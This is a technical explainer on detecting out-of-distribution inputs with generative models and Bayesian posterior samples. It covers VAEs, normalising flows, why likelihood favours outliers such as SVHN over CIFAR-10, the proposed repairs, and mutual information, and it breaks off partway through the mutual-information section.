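# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by the disagreement of a model's posterior samples, in input space and latent space

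## What counts as an unfamiliar input, and what is a model posterior?

Out-of-distribution (OoD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained model comes from the same source as the model's training data. In a standard test, a neural network is trained on FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of items such as T-shirts, trousers and bags, and then receives a picture of a handwritten 7. If the network sorts garments into ten types, it will assign the 7 to one of them, possibly with high confidence. A detector should flag the picture before anyone relies on that answer.

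*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato, 2019) assumes that the training inputs are independent draws from some distribution p\*(x). Given a single new input x\*, the detector has to decide whether it came from p\* or from a different distribution. The paper considers training sets of more than 25,000 inputs, each with more than 500 dimensions (a FashionMNIST picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels). The detector computes a score from x\* and compares it with a threshold. Most of the research concerns the score. The threshold depends on how many false alarms the user can tolerate.

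Whether an input is unfamiliar depends on the training set. In one test, Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato train on eight of the ten FashionMNIST classes and treat the other two as out-of-distribution (OoD), so a sandal can be OoD for one model and ordinary for another. Unfamiliarity also depends on where the input came from, which a detector can't always determine from the input alone. A blank image, for example, could have come from the training distribution or a different one. Researchers therefore judge detectors by their error rates over thousands of inputs.

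### Classifiers and generative models

A classifier computes p(y|x,θ), the probability of each label y given an input x, where θ is the set of all the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers). A generative model computes p(x|θ), a probability or density for the input itself. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe the generative problem as more general, because its goal is to find the distribution of all the variables, not just a map from inputs to labels.

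Given the handwritten 7, a garment classifier must still divide its probability among ten garment classes, because it has no class for "not a garment". Training also encourages it to discard features that don't help tell the labels apart, which may include those that make the 7 strange. A generative model needs no labels and can give the 7 a low density. However, a detector that flags inputs with a low likelihood score, log p(x|θ), is unreliable because these models sometimes give OoD inputs higher density than data like their training data.

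### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

H[p] = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

With natural logarithms, a 50/50 split between two labels has entropy 0.69, and a 90/10 split has 0.33. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL[p‖q] = Σ p(y) log (p(y)/q(y))

For p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.9, 0.1), the KL divergence is 0.51. Swapping p and q gives 0.37, so the order matters. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

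### The variational autoencoder

Much of the work on disagreement among generative models uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. A VAE generates an image in two steps. It draws a latent code z, a short list of numbers, from a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. A network called the decoder, with parameters θ, then turns the code into a distribution over images, p(x|z,θ). The probability of an image is the average over all the codes that might have produced it:

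p(x|θ) = ∫ p(x|z,θ) p(z) dz

This integral has no usable closed form. Estimating it with random codes from the prior would waste nearly all the computation, since most codes decode to something quite unlike x.

The encoder is a second network, with parameters φ, that estimates which codes an image x could plausibly have come from. It takes x and returns a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of the code, which together define a Gaussian q(z|x,φ) over codes. This Gaussian approximates the latent posterior p(z|x,θ), the exact distribution over codes given x, which is as intractable as the integral.

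Training adjusts both networks to maximise the evidence lower bound:

L(x) = E[log p(x|z,θ)] − KL[q(z|x,φ)‖p(z)], averaging over codes z drawn from q(z|x,φ)

The first term is high when codes from the encoder let the decoder rebuild the image. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's Gaussian moves away from the prior. The name comes from an identity:

log p(x|θ) = L(x) + KL[q(z|x,φ)‖p(z|x,θ)]

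The last term cannot be negative, so L(x) never exceeds the true log-likelihood, and the gap between them is the error in the encoder's Gaussian. If an image's log-likelihood is −230 and that error is 4, L(x) is −234.

Once training has finished, importance sampling gives a better estimate of the likelihood. Draw K codes from the encoder's Gaussian and compute

p(x|θ) ≈ (1/K) Σ p(x|zₖ,θ) p(zₖ) / q(zₖ|x,φ)

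The encoder makes useful codes more likely to be drawn, and dividing by q corrects for this. A code ten times as likely under the encoder as under the prior gets a tenth of the weight. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, show that this average is an unbiased estimate of p(x|θ). Its logarithm underestimates log p(x|θ) on average, but the average shortfall shrinks or stays the same as K grows. With K = 1, the expected logarithm is the evidence lower bound.

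*A Tutorial on VAEs* (2020) warns that if the encoder's distribution is too far from the true latent posterior, accurately estimating the likelihood may take a prohibitive number of samples. An encoder trained only on garments may not encode a handwritten 7 well, and Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato expect a single encoder to give confidently wrong codes for such OoD inputs. The likelihood estimated with a VAE for an unfamiliar image therefore depends on the encoder's errors as well as on the density that the decoder defines.

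### Two distributions called "the posterior"

Ordinary training returns one setting of θ, roughly the one that makes the training data most probable. A Bayesian treatment keeps a distribution over settings instead. It starts from a prior p(θ) and weights each setting by how well it accounts for the training data D:

p(θ|D) ∝ p(D|θ) p(θ)

This is the parameter posterior. It is spread out because the data do not determine a single parameter setting. Glazunov and Zarras (2022) point out in *Do Bayesian Variational Autoencoders Know What They Don't Know?* that modern networks have far more parameters than training examples, so several settings may fit the same data.

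A simple example shows why this could help with detection. Suppose the data are two points, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The curves y = x, y = x² and y = x³ all pass through both, but at x = 3 they predict 3, 9 and 27. Curves that fit the data must agree at the data points but can differ elsewhere. Detection by disagreement relies on the hope that large networks behave the same way, so that parameter settings that fit the garments equally well make different predictions for the 7. The definition of the parameter posterior doesn't guarantee this.

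The latent posterior p(z|x,θ) is different from the parameter posterior, although papers on VAEs call both "the posterior". The latent posterior describes uncertainty about the code behind one image, with the parameters held fixed, and each image has its own. If it is wide, many codes could have produced the image, and more training images would not necessarily narrow it. The parameter posterior describes uncertainty about the model as a whole. There is one for the entire training set, and it tends to narrow as data accumulate. An ordinary VAE approximates only the latent posterior. Kingma and Welling's 2013 paper also describes a version with a distribution over the parameters, but only in an appendix, and it leaves the experiments for later. From here on, "posterior" alone means the parameter posterior.

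### How to obtain posterior samples

Nobody can write down the posterior of a large network, so practitioners work with a finite set of parameter settings, θ₁ to θ_M, and treat them as samples from it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, survey the main ways of getting such a set:

- An ensemble consists of several networks that start from different random weights and train independently. Five members is common, at five times the cost of one.
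- Dropout at test time switches off a random subset of the network's units on each pass, so repeated passes over one input act like passes through slightly different networks.
- Variational inference fits a simple distribution, typically an independent Gaussian for each weight, as closely as it can to the posterior in KL divergence, and then draws weights from the fit.
- Stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo follows noisy gradients computed on small batches of data, so that the weights keep moving among plausible settings instead of settling, and stores a copy at intervals (Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato keep one copy per pass through the data).
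- Stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian (SWAG) fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through in its final phase and draws new settings from it.

None of these methods gives exact posterior samples for a large network with finite compute. Gillis and Trappenberg rate ensembles as the strongest method in practice, even though ensembles lack the formal justification of the variational and sampling methods. The usual explanation is that independent training runs reach quite different solutions, whereas dropout and SWAG sample around a single one. Much of the evidence for this ranking comes from classifiers, so the ranking may not hold for VAEs.

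### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A model can be uncertain about an input for two reasons. FashionMNIST has separate classes for shirts and T-shirts, and at 28 × 28 pixels some garments could be either. Every posterior sample may then correctly give the two classes roughly equal probability. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data and would remain even if the correct parameters were known. With the handwritten 7, one sample might give a high probability to "bag" and another to "sandal". This is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about the parameters, and more data of the right kind would reduce it.

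Averaging the samples' predictions can make the two cases look identical, because both averages may be an even split between two labels. The difference shows only in the individual samples, and mutual information is the standard measure of it. The epistemic part is the one that matters for OoD detection, since an ambiguous shirt is not an outlier.

Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either, depending on the model class and the features. The shirts in *Fashion-MNIST* are an example. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) made the dataset by shrinking product photographs from the retailer Zalando, which were originally 762 × 1000 pixels. An ambiguity that would remain however many thumbnails a model trained on might disappear in the full-size photograph.

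### Metrics and benchmarks

To compare scores, researchers mix held-out in-distribution images with OoD images and check how well each score separates them. Suppose higher scores mean "more unusual", five OoD images score 3, 6, 8, 9 and 10, and five in-distribution images score 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OoD image scores higher than a random in-distribution one. The OoD image scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a value well below 0.5 means that the score tends to rate in-distribution images as more unusual than OoD ones.

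The false-positive rate at 80% true positives (FPR80) uses a single threshold instead of all of them. It is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged when the threshold is just low enough to catch 80% of the OoD images, so lower is better. In the example, a threshold of 6 catches four of the five OoD images and wrongly flags the 7, so the FPR80 is 20%.

Neither number reflects how rare OoD inputs are in practice. If one input in a thousand is OoD, a detector with an FPR80 of 10% raises more than a hundred false alarms for each outlier it catches, even though it would score well on a balanced benchmark.

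Two pairs of datasets recur in this literature. The greyscale pair is MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and FashionMNIST, which contains photographs of fashion products. Xiao and colleagues deliberately gave FashionMNIST the same format as MNIST, with 70,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels in ten classes, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They also inverted the brightness of the photographs, which turned the light backgrounds dark. A detector therefore has to distinguish the two datasets by image content, not by image size or file format. The colour pair is CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and SVHN (Street View House Numbers), which contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. One dataset in each pair supplies the training data and the other supplies the outliers. Swapping these roles can give a quite different result.

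### Three things to test

Input-space detection tests an input, such as an image x in the clothes-and-digits case. The detector computes a score from the probabilities that the posterior samples assign either to the image or to its labels.

Latent-point detection means deciding whether a latent code z is itself OoD, before it is decoded. This is useful in automatic chemical design, where researchers train a VAE on known molecules and then search its latent space for codes with a high predicted value of some property. The search tends to drift into regions far from the training data, where the decoder may turn a code into an invalid molecule. The latent space is smaller than the input space, typically under 100 dimensions in the setting that Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato describe, but labelled test cases are hard to find because no dataset lists which codes are outliers.

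Representation-space detection also works with a list of numbers inside a network, but it starts from a real input. It passes the image through an encoder or the early layers of a classifier and scores the resulting features, for example by their distance from the features of the training classes. This works only if the features preserve what makes the input unusual. If the encoder maps a handwritten 7 to the same features as a pair of trousers, no score computed from those features can distinguish the two images.

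## Why do generative models give high likelihood to inputs unlike their training data?

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2018) reports that, on common image datasets, generative models often gave outliers a higher density than images like those they were trained on. The paper tested a method Christopher Bishop proposed in 1994, which flags inputs with low likelihood. The method seems sound because training raises the density at the training images, and a density has to integrate to one, so it ought to be low elsewhere.

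### The reversal

They tested a VAE, a PixelCNN (which predicts each pixel from the pixels before it) and Glow, which is a normalising flow. A normalising flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a code z = f(x) of the same size, with a fixed density, usually Gaussian, over the codes. Its log-likelihood is exact:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second term, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. Most of the analysis concerns Glow because, unlike a VAE, it has no encoder errors to distort its likelihood.

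The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averages 3.46 bits on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 on SVHN house numbers. A Glow model trained on FashionMNIST averages 2.96 on garments and 1.83 on MNIST digits. The gap is about one bit per pixel value, and a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so the average log-likelihood is about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), higher for the house numbers than for the CIFAR-10 images.

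The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods sits to the right of the CIFAR-10 one, so a few unusual images do not cause the effect. The PixelCNN and the VAE show the same shift, as does a Glow trained on CelebA (photographs of faces) and tested on SVHN. A Glow trained on ImageNet gives higher likelihood to SVHN and, by a smaller margin, to CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet. However, a Glow trained on SVHN does not give higher likelihood to CIFAR-10. Images of a single colour score best of all, at 0.59 bits under the CIFAR-10 model.

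Stopping training early does not help, since SVHN gets the higher likelihood throughout training. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained five Glow models from different starting weights and averaged their likelihoods, but the gap hardly changed. On this pair of datasets, averaging over posterior samples doesn't fix the likelihood score. Any benefit from several samples would have to come from the differences between them, which averaging discards.

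Newer models have the same problem. Montazeran and Köthe (2025), in *OOD Detection with Immature Models*, reproduced the reversal with Glow. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained flows with flow matching, a more recent method. The likelihood score had an AUROC of 0.105 with CIFAR-10 as training data and SVHN as outliers, and 0.980 with the roles swapped.

### Curvature and variance

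Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term. When they split Glow's log-likelihood into its two parts, log p(z) was slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be for out-of-distribution images, but the volume term was much higher. They then built a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. This version still assigned higher likelihood to SVHN, so a varying volume term can't be the whole cause.

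Their explanation compares the average log-likelihood of the outlier distribution q with that of the training distribution p\*. They expand log p(x) to second order around a point x₀ and assume that both distributions have their mean there, which gives

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p\*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p\*)}

Here ∇² log p is the curvature of the model's log-density, and Σ_q and Σ_p\* are the covariance matrices of the two datasets. Near a peak the curvature is negative. If the outliers vary less than the training data, the two negative signs cancel and the outliers get higher likelihoods.

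A standard normal model shows the effect. Its log-density is −x²/2 plus a constant. Without the constant, the log-density averages −0.5 for zero-mean data with variance 1 and −0.125 for zero-mean data with variance 0.25. The narrower data's average log-density is therefore 0.375 nats higher per dimension, or 1,152 nats higher over 3,072 independent dimensions.

For the constant-volume Glow, the expression reduces to a sum over the three colour channels of a squared weight, which can't be negative, times the drop in variance from CIFAR-10 to SVHN (12.3, 6.5 and 14.5). The formula therefore predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the network's parameters are, which fits the unchanged gap in the five-model ensemble. It also predicts that reducing an image's contrast towards grey should raise its likelihood, and it did. As the paper puts it, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly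 the same mean and a smaller variance.

They call the approximation crude, and it holds only near x₀. The result that applies for any parameter setting is limited to constant-volume flows, so it doesn't apply to ordinary Glow, PixelCNN or VAEs.

### Is the architecture to blame?

Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, objected that this analysis considers each pixel's variance separately and ignores how pixels vary together. For example, a ball in the hole of a ring has the same mean as the ring and less variance, but the two don't overlap.

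They checked whether the image datasets overlap. A plane in pixel space separates MNIST from FashionMNIST completely. A plane between CIFAR-10 and SVHN misclassifies 18% of the CIFAR-10 images and 15% of the SVHN images, but a network with three hidden units, given only the first 30 principal components, classifies 95.6% and 99.1% correctly. They concluded that overlap between the datasets doesn't explain the reversal and blamed optimisation and the architecture of the earlier models, particularly convolutional networks and coupling layers (described below).

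A classifier's ability to separate two datasets isn't enough to show that a density model can, because the classifier trains on examples of both, while the density model trains on only one and isn't penalized for giving the other high likelihood. The models that Just and Ghosal trained are stronger evidence that density models can separate them. Two autoregressive flows without convolutions distinguished CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 1.0, as did a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. The Gaussian gave CIFAR-10 test images an average log-likelihood of about 5,060 and SVHN images about −199,300.

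The second-order formula can accommodate this. For a Gaussian fitted to the training data, with equal means, the expected difference is exactly

½ (d − Tr[Σ_p\*⁻¹ Σ_q])

where d is the number of dimensions. Suppose the training data have variance 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and the outliers have 0.5 and 0.1. The outliers have less variance in total, but the trace is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5, so they score 4.25 nats lower on average. One direction in which the training data barely vary is enough to expose them. The SVHN images must differ from CIFAR-10 along some such directions, and the formula for constant-volume Glow, which adds up variances pixel by pixel, can't register that.

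In the same paper, results on the greyscale pair were worse. The most flexible flow, BNAF (block neural autoregressive flow), had an AUROC of 0.5 when trained on FashionMNIST and gave the digits a slightly higher average log-likelihood than the garments, 1,943 against 1,906. The Gaussian scored 0.865, a small autoregressive flow 0.918 and a much larger one 0.735, so extra capacity did not help. Representing each image by its first 100 principal components raised BNAF's AUROC to 0.991. The digits that still received high likelihoods were mostly 1s, which look like trousers. A flexible density model can apparently detect out-of-distribution inputs, but fitting one to raw pixels by maximum likelihood doesn't reliably produce a model that does.

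### The entropy of the outliers

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, gave a more general account that needs no approximation. If Q is the distribution of the outliers and P_θ the model, then

E_Q[log p(x|θ)] = −KL[Q‖P_θ] − H[Q]

The first term measures how badly the model fits the outliers, which is what a detector needs. The second is the entropy of the outliers themselves (for continuous data, an integral takes the place of the sum in the definition). The same identity holds for the training distribution P, so the outliers score higher on average whenever

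KL[Q‖P_θ] + H[Q] < KL[P‖P_θ] + H[P]

Images of house numbers are simpler than photographs of animals and vehicles and presumably have much lower entropy, which can raise their average likelihood enough to outweigh a large mismatch with the model.

In Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments, a Glow trained on SVHN averages 2.06 bits per dimension on SVHN test images. No model can average fewer bits than the entropy, so H[Q] is at most about 2.06. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averages 2.39 on the same images, so KL[Q‖P_θ] is at least about 0.33 bits per dimension, or 1,020 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model therefore fits SVHN images poorly, yet it gives them a higher density than it gives CIFAR-10 images.

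Likelihoods may vary widely around their average, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also bound the chance that a random outlier gets a higher likelihood than a random in-distribution image. If μ is the gap between the means and σ² is the sum of the two variances, that chance is at least 1 − σ²/μ² by Chebyshev's inequality. With a gap of 5σ, the outlier would have the higher likelihood in at least 96% of pairs. They ran no experiments because entropy is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

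Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, supplied some evidence for the entropy account. Adding Gaussian noise to images raises their entropy, so if the account is right, noisy images of house numbers (SVHN) should receive lower likelihoods. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 or on CelebA, the AUROC against SVHN rose steadily with the noise and approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01. However, noise also makes the images fit the model worse, so the KL term may have risen as well, and the experiment doesn't measure how much each term contributed.

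Their proposed detector uses features from a classifier pretrained on ImageNet to compare a test image with stored training images. It adds more noise to images that are less similar, then computes the flow's likelihood. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, this raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.992. Giving the flow only the noise scored 0.994, and the similarity measure alone scored 0.995. So on this benchmark the detection comes from the pretrained features, and the flow's likelihood mainly reflects the noise level.

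### Subtracting a second likelihood

If the entropy of the input distorts the score, a second model can cancel it. Let r(x) be the density of a reference model R. The average likelihood ratio over the outliers is

E_Q[log p(x|θ) − log r(x)] = KL[Q‖R] − KL[Q‖P_θ]

and H[Q] has dropped out. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem offer this as the reason that several earlier repairs work. It depends on the reference model, which must not fit the outliers much worse than it fits the training data.

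Ren and colleagues had arrived at the likelihood ratio in 2019 by different reasoning. An image's background can dominate its likelihood, so they trained the reference model on randomly perturbed copies of the training images, to destroy the objects but keep the background statistics. If both models assign similar likelihoods to the background, subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood from the original model's leaves the part that depends on the object. The method requires a second model and a choice of perturbation, but no outliers. Schirrmeister and colleagues instead trained their reference model on millions of unrelated images.

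Serrà and colleagues observed in 2020 that likelihood follows image complexity, which they measured by the size of the file that a compressor such as PNG produces. If L(x) is the compressed size in bits, their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x|θ) − L(x)

with higher values more unusual. This too is a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that spends L(x) bits on an image implicitly gives it probability 2^(−L(x)). The score measures how much better the trained model does than a general-purpose one. Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph costs the model 10,600 bits and PNG 17,000, and a house number costs them 7,300 and 12,000. The house number has the higher likelihood, but the model saves only 4,700 bits on it against 6,400 on the photograph, so its score is higher and the detector ranks it as more unusual. Bomatter and colleagues point out that many kinds of data have no suitable compressor.

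For VAEs, where these ratios work less well, Zhisheng Xiao, Qing Yan and Yali Amit proposed likelihood regret in 2020. For each test image, the method briefly fine-tunes the model on that image alone and scores the image by the resulting gain in log-likelihood.

### Local pixel correlations

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined how flows compute the likelihood. Glow and similar flows consist of coupling layers, which leave half of the values unchanged, feed them to a network, and use its output to shift and rescale the other half. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a layer can predict a pixel from its neighbours without representing the object in the picture. This works on almost any natural image, and even better on smooth ones.

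If a flow predicts a pixel with a Gaussian error and adjusts its scale to match, halving the error adds one bit to that pixel's log-likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues measured a gap of 1.08 bits per dimension on the colour pair and 1.13 on the greyscale pair. Smooth pictures would produce a gap of that size if their pixels could be predicted with about half the error. The gap would appear mainly in the volume term, which accounts for the rescaling, as it did in ordinary Glow.

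Kirichenko and colleagues proposed changing which pixels each coupling layer predicts from which others, and modeling features from a pretrained network instead of pixels. Scoring features raises separate questions that belong under representation-space detection.

### Typical sets

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that high density is the wrong thing to look for, because in a high-dimensional space the region of highest density may contain almost none of the probability.

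The log-density of a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions is about −919 − ‖x‖²/2 at a point x, so it is highest at the origin. For a random sample, however, ‖x‖² is the sum of 1,000 squared standard normals and averages 1,000. Samples therefore lie close to a radius of √1000 ≈ 31.6, where the log-density is about 500 nats lower than at the origin. This happens because volume grows so quickly with radius. A thin shell at half that radius has a density higher by a factor of e³⁷⁵ than an equally thin shell at radius 31.6, but its volume is smaller by a factor of 2⁹⁹⁹, or about e⁶⁹². The outer shell therefore contains about e³¹⁷ times as much probability.

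The log-density of samples has a standard deviation of about 22 nats, so the log-density at the origin is more than 20 standard deviations above the mean. A detector that flags low density would therefore rate an input at the origin as the least anomalous. On this view, images of house numbers and blank images are near the center of the CIFAR-10 model's distribution, where training images almost never fall.

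The typicality test therefore flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. For a single input, its score is

T(x) = |−log p(x|θ) − Ĥ|

where Ĥ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. In the Gaussian example, Ĥ is about 1,419 and the origin gives 919, so T is 500. A typical sample gives about 20.

In Bomatter and colleagues' experiments, this raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.105 to 0.790. Against CelebA it lowered the AUROC from 0.496 to 0.421, because the faces' likelihoods are in the same range as those of CIFAR-10 images but closer together. The test also flags CIFAR-10's own photographs with plain backgrounds, which have very high likelihoods.

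Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem identify a deeper weakness, which is that outliers could have a different entropy and a different KL divergence that still add up to the usual likelihood. A test based on a single number can also miss obvious outliers. In 1,000 dimensions, the point with every coordinate equal to 1 has a squared length of exactly 1,000, so it passes the typicality test even though its coordinates look nothing like random draws. Bomatter and colleagues' method catches such cases. They map an image to the flow's code and test whether its coordinates look like independent normal draws, using one statistic for the shape of their distribution and another for correlations between them. The method scored 0.946 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.671 against CelebA. It sometimes flags ordinary images with large flat backgrounds, because the flat patch remains visible in the code.

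Kim and Yoon compared the repairs on one type of flow, a residual flow. The table gives AUROCs for six of their ten dataset pairs.

| Training data → outliers | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Typicality test | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.363 | 0.702 |
| FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.770 | 0.972 |
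| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.608 | 0.183 |
| MNIST → FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.969 | 0.087 |

All of the repairs help on the pair that made the problem famous, but none is reliable on every pair. With MNIST as training data, two of them make an excellent detector worse than chance. The plain likelihood also separates garments from digits well here, though Glow failed on that pair, so whether the likelihoods reverse depends partly on the model.

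### Estimation error

In 2021, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath disputed the typical-set explanation, which supposes that outliers fall inside the region the training distribution covers, in a part with high density but little probability. They think this is wrong for datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which they take not to overlap. If the process that produced CIFAR-10 would never yield a house number, its true density there is zero, and a model that gives house numbers high density has estimated it wrongly. The remedy would be better models, not a different test on the same likelihood. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept part of this. With a perfect model and no overlap, KL[Q‖P_θ] would be infinite and the outliers' average log-likelihood would be minus infinity, which nobody observes.

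A model can give unfamiliar images high likelihood while assigning them very little total probability. If a model draws its images from the CIFAR-10 Glow 99% of the time and from the SVHN Glow 1% of the time, CIFAR-10 images lose at most 0.01 nats out of roughly 7,400, which would barely affect training. House numbers lose at most 4.6 nats compared with the SVHN Glow alone, and still score about 3,000 nats higher than the CIFAR-10 images. Even if the SVHN share were one in 10¹⁰⁰, too small for a house number ever to turn up among the model's samples, house numbers would score more than 2,700 nats higher. Maximum likelihood strongly penalises a model for giving too little density to training images, but hardly penalises it for putting a small amount of probability elsewhere. If the images there are simple, that small amount is enough to make their density very high.

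### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argued in 2020 that even a perfect density model can't guarantee detection, because density depends on how one chooses to describe the data. If y = g(x) is an invertible change of variable, then

p(y) = p(x) / |dy/dx|

Stretching the scale around a point lowers the density there, and squeezing it raises the density. Changing the scale this way loses no information, but it can completely change how points rank by density. Suppose x is a waiting time with density e^(−x), which is highest at x = 0. The density of log x is highest at x = 1. If we use density to judge which waiting times are most ordinary, the answer depends on whether we record the times or their logarithms.

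The extreme case transforms the variable by its own cumulative distribution function, F(x), the probability of a value no greater than x. The slope of F is p(x), so u = F(x) has density p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. No threshold on that density can single out any value, even though u determines x exactly. For images, Montazeran and Köthe mention the more ordinary choice of describing colours by red, green and blue or by hue, saturation and brightness.

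A likelihood ratio does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. The same is true of any score that depends only on the ratios between several models' densities for one input. The result of the typicality test can change, because both p(x) and its average change with the coordinates.

Coordinate dependence can't explain every case of the reversal. Nalisnick and colleagues' PixelCNN also assigned higher likelihood to SVHN, even though it gave a probability to each discrete pixel value, and relabelling the values one for one leaves such probabilities unchanged.

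### A fault in SVHN

Some of the evidence comes from a flawed dataset. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) found in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* that SVHN's official training and test images come from different distributions. They used the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the features a pretrained classifier computes for two sets of images. Two random subsets of the training images were 3.3 apart, but a training subset and a test subset were 16.7 apart. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2.

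A diffusion model and a VAE trained on SVHN gave higher likelihood to the test images than to the training images, although the opposite is normal. The test set seems to cover part of the same range of images but contain a larger share of easy ones. The difference hardly affects classifiers, which may be why it went undetected for so long. Mixing the two sets and splitting them again at random removed the mismatch.

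Detection experiments usually use SVHN's test images as the outliers. These images are simpler than SVHN as a whole, so they probably exaggerate the reversal, in which outliers get higher likelihoods than in-distribution images, for models trained on CIFAR-10. When SVHN is the training set, its test images probably make likelihood seem better at detecting outliers than it is, because they get unusually high likelihoods. The simplicity of SVHN's test images can't fully explain the reversal, because it also occurs between FashionMNIST and MNIST.

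### Tabular data

Outside images, the reversal seems to be rare. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, trained a simple flow on the normal records in each of 47 tabular datasets and used its likelihood to find the anomalies. The AUROC was below 0.5 on only one, a yeast dataset, where it was 0.465 and eight of the 13 other detectors also fell below 0.5. The flow's average AUROC was 0.858, the highest of all the methods. They chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC over these same datasets, so every score is probably somewhat too high.

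One proposed explanation is dimension. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If each added dimension contributes a little to the entropy gap, the gap grows with the number of dimensions. To test this, images were reduced to a smaller set of roughly independent components. With CIFAR-100 as training data and SVHN as outliers, the AUROC was 0.08 with 1,024 components and 0.35 with 30. With the roles swapped, it fell from 0.99 to 0.86. Reducing the dimension moved both results towards 0.5, so dimension seems to amplify an existing entropy gap, in either direction. It doesn't create the gap, and the first ranking was still reversed with 30 components. The flow in this test had no convolutional layers, which is evidence against convolutions being the only cause.

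Their other explanation is that columns in a table are less correlated than pixels. They estimated how many dimensions each dataset really varies in and divided by the number of columns or pixel values. The ratio was at most 2% for four image datasets and much higher for typical tables, such as 70% for a table of gamma-ray measurements. Of the 28 tables on which the flow did not rank in the top two, 82% had a ratio below 50%, but that means little without the corresponding figure for the other 19 tables. Anomalies in tables may also be more scattered than normal records, which would give them higher entropy and lower likelihood.

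### Which explanations fit together

Low variance, simple content, predictable neighbouring pixels and low entropy largely describe the same property of SVHN and MNIST images. An image whose pixels are easy to predict from one another varies less, compresses better and receives a higher density. Ren and colleagues' explanation is similar, since the background is often the predictable part of an image. Le Lan and Dinh's argument is compatible with all these explanations, because it concerns what one can infer from a density in principle.

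Entropy can't be the only cause, because H[P] and H[Q] depend only on the data and not on the model. Yet Glow assigns SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, while Just and Ghosal's Gaussian assigns it a far lower one. The difference between the models must lie in the KL terms, which means that Glow gives house numbers far more density than is desirable for detection. The entropy account and the criticisms of architecture are therefore complementary, because the outliers' low entropy gives them an advantage in likelihood that the model fails to cancel.

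The disagreement is over whether a perfect model of the training distribution would also give outliers higher likelihood. The typical-set account implies that it could, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath deny it for the standard image pairs. The answer depends on whether the process that produced CIFAR-10 has any chance, however small, of producing a picture like those in SVHN. Fifty thousand training images are too few to show whether it does, since a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰ would be enough to give the SVHN images higher likelihood.

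## How does mutual information measure disagreement among a classifier's posterior samples?

Averaging posterior samples discards the differences between them. These differences are easiest to measure in a classifier, where each sample gives a short list of label probabilities. Mutual information is a single number that measures how much those lists differ.

### Entropy of the average, average of the entropies

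Suppose M posterior samples classify an input x. Let p_m(y) = p(y|x,θ_m) be the prediction of sample m, and let p̄(y) be the average of all M predictions. The mutual information between the label y and the parameters θ is

I(y;θ|x,D) = H[p̄] − (1/M) Σ H[p_m]

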